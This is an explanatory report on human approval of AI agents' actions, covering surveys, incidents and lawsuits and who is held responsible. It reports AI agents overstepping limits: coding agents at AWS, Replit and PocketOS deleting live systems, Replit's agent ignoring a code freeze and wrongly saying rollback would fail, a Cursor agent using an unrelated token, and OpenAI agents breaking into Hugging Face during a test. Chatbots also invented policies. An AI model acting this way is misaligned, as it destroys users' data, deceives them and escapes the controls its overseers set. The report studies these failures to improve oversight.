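Cognizant, an IT services company, has a more specific rule, but the published description gives no numerical threshold. Its chief AI officer says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that people must sign off on transactions its agents initiate, according to criteria such as legal review, regulation and ethics. As trust grows, the company lets agents decide more on their own and has other agents flag the cases that need a person. In the same article, the consultant Dan Leiva says that reviewers need to be able to stop a decision without being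 punished, which a written rule doesn't guarantee.

The best survey of working systems is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025). It draws on 20 interviews and responses from 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% were evaluated mainly by people.

A ten-step limit restricts how long the agent works but doesn't cap the damage it can do. The shop's agent needs only four steps to read a complaint, find the order, check the policy and pay $3,400. "Evaluation" can mean grading a sample of the agent's answers, which doesn't stop any of them from taking effect.

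None of these surveys asks companies for the amount above which a person must approve an agent's action, or whether anyone checks that the person does. A shop with a policy that "managers approve large refunds" could count as well governed in all of them, even if nobody had defined "large" and an administrator had deleted the rule. Asking companies what their limit is, and how many payments above it went out last month without approval, would separate such a shop from one with working controls. Surveys could also ask how many planted errors the approvers caught, since Zhu and Cai want to judge oversight by what reviewers detect and how well they intervene, not by whether an approval button exists.

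## Incidents and lawsuits, and who was held responsible

Unlike the surveys, incident reports and court files can show who set the limit, whether anyone used it, and who bore the consequences when it failed. Most of the accounts come from interested parties, such as a founder who lost his data or a company defending its product. Courts have made findings of fact in few of the lawsuits.

### Amazon's agent and Amazon's engineer

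In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people told the Financial Times. Kiro set out to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

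Amazon blames the outage on "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. A senior employee told the newspaper there had been at least two outages. Amazon first replied that the second didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be accurate if the agent broke only an internal system.

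According to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon's replies don't make clear whether the engineer mistakenly approved a request that day or somebody had turned the requests off, so that nobody was asked to approve the deletion. The deletion succeeded in either case because the role was overly broad, but that doesn't explain why nobody stopped it.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. But after the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it thought a second approver would have helped. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

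### A freeze that Replit's agent could ignore

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

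The freeze was the strictest possible threshold, and the customer had set it. But it was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. He called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation protects customers even if they haven't declared a freeze, and it doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's actions.

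The agent wrote that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A language model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he does now, he would have challenged the agent when it reported deleting the database.

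### Four companies and one deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, alleges that the agent then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

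Crane says he created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. He alleges that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

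Railway already had some protection against this mistake, but only on the route that people normally use. Someone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion sent through the API, the route for other software, took effect immediately. Each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented the loss:

| Company | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (model) | How readily the model works around an obstacle without asking |
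| Cursor (coding tool) | Whether a command waits for approval |
| Railway (hosting) | What a token permits, and whether a deletion is final |
| PocketOS (customer) | Where it kept the token, which settings it chose, and whether it had a separate backup |

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves Anthropic's responsibility for another time. He cites Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands and the rules PocketOS had written for the agent. He doesn't mention whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without asking, so it's unclear from his account whether Cursor's approval gate failed or was off. His main evidence that the agent broke its rules is a "confession" it wrote afterwards, which has the same weakness as the explanation from Replit's agent.

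The rental businesses bore much of the immediate loss. On the Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from Stripe payment histories, calendars and emails. He published his post before Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab says PocketOS now has all its data back, but the recovery came too late for the Saturday bookings. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

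Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's remedy looks better for this kind of mistake because it doesn't add to anyone's queue of approvals, but it works only if somebody notices the deletion within two days. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the owner of an archive that staff open once a quarter might not notice in time.

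### Promises made by sales and service agents

Outside software, the known cases are smaller and there is less evidence for them. CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means*, a blog post from a company that sells customer-service software, retells a New York Times story about a man who asked an agent to help him get a meeting at Davos. The agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without his approval. Despite its title, the post describes only an agreement, not a payment. Requiring approval for payments would have caught the transfer, but only after the agent had agreed to the sponsorship.

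In another case, a customer spent an hour negotiating with a small British shop's chatbot and talked it up to an 80% discount. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the chatbot issued a coupon code and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The shop cancelled the order. The story rests on a social media post, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, the shop could have prevented the problem by requiring human approval for any discount above, say, 20%.

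Other agents gave customers wrong information. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports that an AI tool at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian toilet-paper company, told a customer that the price was about to double. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. A co-founder had to correct it on Reddit, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Neither statement triggered a payment, so a threshold based on payments would not have sent either one to a person for approval.

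Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the opposite. When Air Canada refused his claim, he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

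Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that the tribunal found the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A company that had taken reasonable care might have a defence, so the ruling is narrower than PYMNTS's conclusion that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems tell people. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind courts in other countries.

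Air Canada did not require human approval for the chatbot's answer, and reviewing every answer would rarely have been worthwhile. The damages alone were C$650.88. If a review cost C$4 and caught every error, it would pay for itself only if more than about 0.6% of answers caused a loss that large. Having the chatbot send every question about bereavement fares to an employee would have been much cheaper.

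Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains why a shop could still be held responsible even if its agent had no authority to promise a refund. The promise may not change the contract, but it may still mislead a customer who reasonably relied on it. A chatbot that answers confidently about a dispute could also cause the company to miss a legal deadline. The shopper with the torn coat would have a stronger case if the agent promised her $340 inside her own account, with the order on the screen, than if she had spent an hour talking it into an 80% discount.

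### When employers set the criteria and a supplier screens

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. The timing suggests that no recruiter read the application, although it doesn't prove that software rejected him.

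Workday denies discriminating and says its customers control their own hiring decisions. Mobley sued only the supplier, so the court had to decide whether Workday could be liable for decisions that employers are supposed to make.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to go ahead. She held that Workday could count as the employers' legal agent, acting on their behalf, if they had handed it a task employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from providing software that only applies an employer's criteria. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

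In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that its software had processed 1.1 billion rejections in the period concerned. Neither this ruling nor the earlier one decided whether the software discriminated.

If the July 2024 reasoning stands, a supplier takes on less risk when the employer writes the rule. An employer that rejects everyone without a nursing licence has set its own threshold, and the software only applies it, but when the software ranks nurses by how well they seem to fit the job, the supplier has helped choose who advances. The EU's SCHUFA ruling makes a similar point about credit scores.

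Suppliers have also paid to end such cases. World Journal's *男子奔喪購機票AI客服答可退款 航司不認帳消費者告贏*, an article in a Chinese-language newspaper, reports a lawyer's talk in Los Angeles about a company that screened tenants for landlords. The company paid $2.28 million to settle claims that its system treated applicants with housing vouchers unfairly. It paid even though landlords had the final say, but the settlement isn't a finding that it broke the law. The lawyer also described a pending suit by 26 former Meta employees, who allege that Meta used AI to help choose whom to lay off.

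### Doctors' sign-off at two insurers

Cigna, a US health insurer, included a doctor's approval in its procedure for rejecting claims, but plaintiffs allege that this review was a formality. Cigna's software checked whether the company accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the software sent the claim to a doctor, who could reject such claims in batches.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the report. It says the software is simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care.

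Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The health plan called for a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary. Taking the patients' allegations as true, the judge found that Cigna couldn't reasonably interpret the plan as letting an algorithm decide.

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment and disciplined employees who deviated from them. If so, the medically trained reviewers lacked the authority to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth says the tool only informs planning and that its doctors make the coverage decisions.

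The complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90%, because patients who appealed a denial allegedly won over 90% of the time. But it also alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials that were never reviewed on appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among those remaining denials is probably lower, though it could still be very high.

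In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the breach of contract claim and a related good-faith claim. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions, and the court could check whether the company had kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

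In both cases the insurer's own documents gave the patients something to enforce. The shop's handbook also requires a manager to review large refunds, but a shopper probably couldn't enforce a rule written for staff. She would have a much better argument if the shop's terms of sale promised that "a member of our team reviews every refused refund". Businesses therefore have an incentive to promise less human review, unless a regulator or a large client insists on it.

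### Whether the approver takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

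One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. Operators took it to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. An approver who sees only "refund $340" has a similar problem, because the screen shows the proposed refund but not whether the coat is torn.

The related term "liability sponge" fits cases where a company puts a person in the process partly to take the blame in its place. The approver can serve that purpose even without the time, information or authority to prevent an error.

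Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's examples, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A separate article on Mondaq uses the crash to illustrate automation bias, arguing that the pilots had lost the habit of trusting their own judgement because the machine had been right for so long. The article doesn't mention that ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, after which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a problem they had rarely practised. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different remedies. Better habits would help if the pilots trusted the system too much, but its designers share the responsibility if it gave the pilots control at the worst moment.

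In the clearest case of an individual facing legal consequences, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

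US safety investigators found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about drivers' fading attention. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Vasquez could still see the road and brake, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

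The other cases mostly don't fit this pattern:

| Case | Person placed to stop it | Main target of blame | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The engineer | User access settings, according to Amazon | Amazon and users of one tool |
| Replit | Nobody | Replit, which accepted it | Lemkin, with a refund promised |
| PocketOS | Unclear | Cursor and Railway, according to Crane | PocketOS and its clients |
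| Air Canada | Nobody | The chatbot, according to the airline | The airline |
| Cigna | The doctors | Cigna, according to the patients | Patients, unless they win |
| Uber | The safety driver | The driver, and partly Uber | Herzberg; Uber also settled with her family |

Amazon's "user error" explanation comes closest, because it blames the person using the product rather than the product. Even so, Amazon publicly blamed a role's settings and didn't name the engineer. Air Canada instead blamed its chatbot, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

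Civil claims usually target companies, because they can pay and the law often holds employers responsible for what their staff do. This makes the liability sponge a weaker prediction of who pays. An approver is more likely to lose a job or a professional licence, and a lawsuit against the employer may not record either loss. Mondaq warns that a lawyer or doctor who always defers to an agent may have trouble defending their own conduct later. A doctor's approvals could therefore help an insurer claim that a person reviewed each case, even if the doctor could not explain to a licensing board how they reviewed them.

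### Exclusions and new cover from insurers

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which would deny coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

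As written, these exclusions apply even when a person approved the action. A shop whose policy has the Berkley wording could pay someone to review every refund and still have no cover for a claim arising from the agent's work.

Other insurers sell the missing cover. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies, through the startup Armilla, that pay for court claims when an AI product performs badly and harms a customer or third party. Payment depends on whether the product does worse than expected. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when the policy began and later dropped to 85%, the insurer might pay. One wrong answer about a bereavement fare, from a chatbot that was performing as expected, probably wouldn't qualify.

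Neither approach makes cover conditional on human approval, but a cyber insurance case shows how such a condition could work. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, stated in its insurance application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, its insurer, Travelers, sued in 2022 to cancel the policy, alleging that the company used this authentication only for its firewall. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy.

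An insurer could similarly ask the shop whether a person approves every refund above $200. If the shop said yes and an administrator later deleted the rule, the insurer might refuse to pay. That risk would give the shop a reason to check that the rule was still there, which neither platform's usage policy does in practice. Before giving a discount, the insurer would still need evidence that the approvers caught errors and didn't just approve every refund.

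### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

To price such a policy, an insurer has to know how often agents fail. The known incidents aren't enough to calculate that rate, which requires counts of all the failures and of all the occasions on which one could have happened. Nobody has published how many databases agents have worked on, and three famous deletions would be alarming if the total were 1,000 but much less so if it were 10 million.

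The count of failures is also incomplete. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news, so an incident has to be reported there to be counted. The PocketOS incident made the news because the company's founder posted about it on X. A shop that wrongly refunds $340 probably won't tell a reporter, and a newspaper won't cover a wrong refund that an approver stopped.

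Incident records based on early news coverage can also miss later developments. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", while the AI Incident Database adds that Railway helped recover the data. Someone who combined the two lists without checking for duplicates would count the event twice and might record two different levels of harm.

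The cases can't show how much an enforced gate helps, either. Suppose three agents each deleted data when nothing forced them to wait for a person's approval. If 90% of all agents run that way, three incidents picked at random would have a 73% chance of sharing this feature even if gates made no difference. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar agents with and without a gate, and count harmless actions as well as harmful ones.

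Although it is only one case, the Replit incident shows that a business can't assume an agent will obey a code freeze just because somebody told it to.

### Accountability gaps

At PocketOS, nobody seems to have decided that a token for managing web domains should be able to delete the live database. That threshold resulted from a default, a confusing menu and a forgotten file. The broad role at AWS may have come about in a similar way. To avoid permissions that nobody chose, a business could keep a short record of each agent's limits, who chose them, when, and who may change them. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers inventory everything an agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such an inventory might have turned up the token at PocketOS.

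An approver without real authority is harder to detect from records, because the log looks complete. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, an auditor would find a qualified reviewer for each decision and would have to ask what happened to employees who disagreed with the tool. At Cigna, the time spent per claim would be more useful evidence. Mondaq recommends that organisations support people who stop an agent when something looks slightly wrong, so that stopping is normal and doesn't count against them.

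When several suppliers share control, each can point to something another could have done. Crane can blame Railway's API, Railway can point to the token, and Workday can point to the employer's criteria. Jenkins and colleagues call for research on models that identify who controls each part of an agent's work, and when the duty to monitor, intervene or compensate passes to someone else. Such models would rely on detailed logs, which raise privacy concerns. In the UnitedHealth case, logs detailed enough to show who made each decision would also contain patients' medical histories.

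The people harmed often have no contract with any of the companies. The drivers waiting for rental cars had no agreement with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and Mobley had never hired Workday. A limit on liability in a supplier's contract does not help them, because it only divides the loss between the businesses that signed it.

This can happen to companies too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The research organisation METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face had no say in what those agents could do without a person's approval. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the company that was hacked pays for the cleanup in such a case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the attack, but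 a rental driver or a rejected job applicant is less likely to have an attorney general take up their case.
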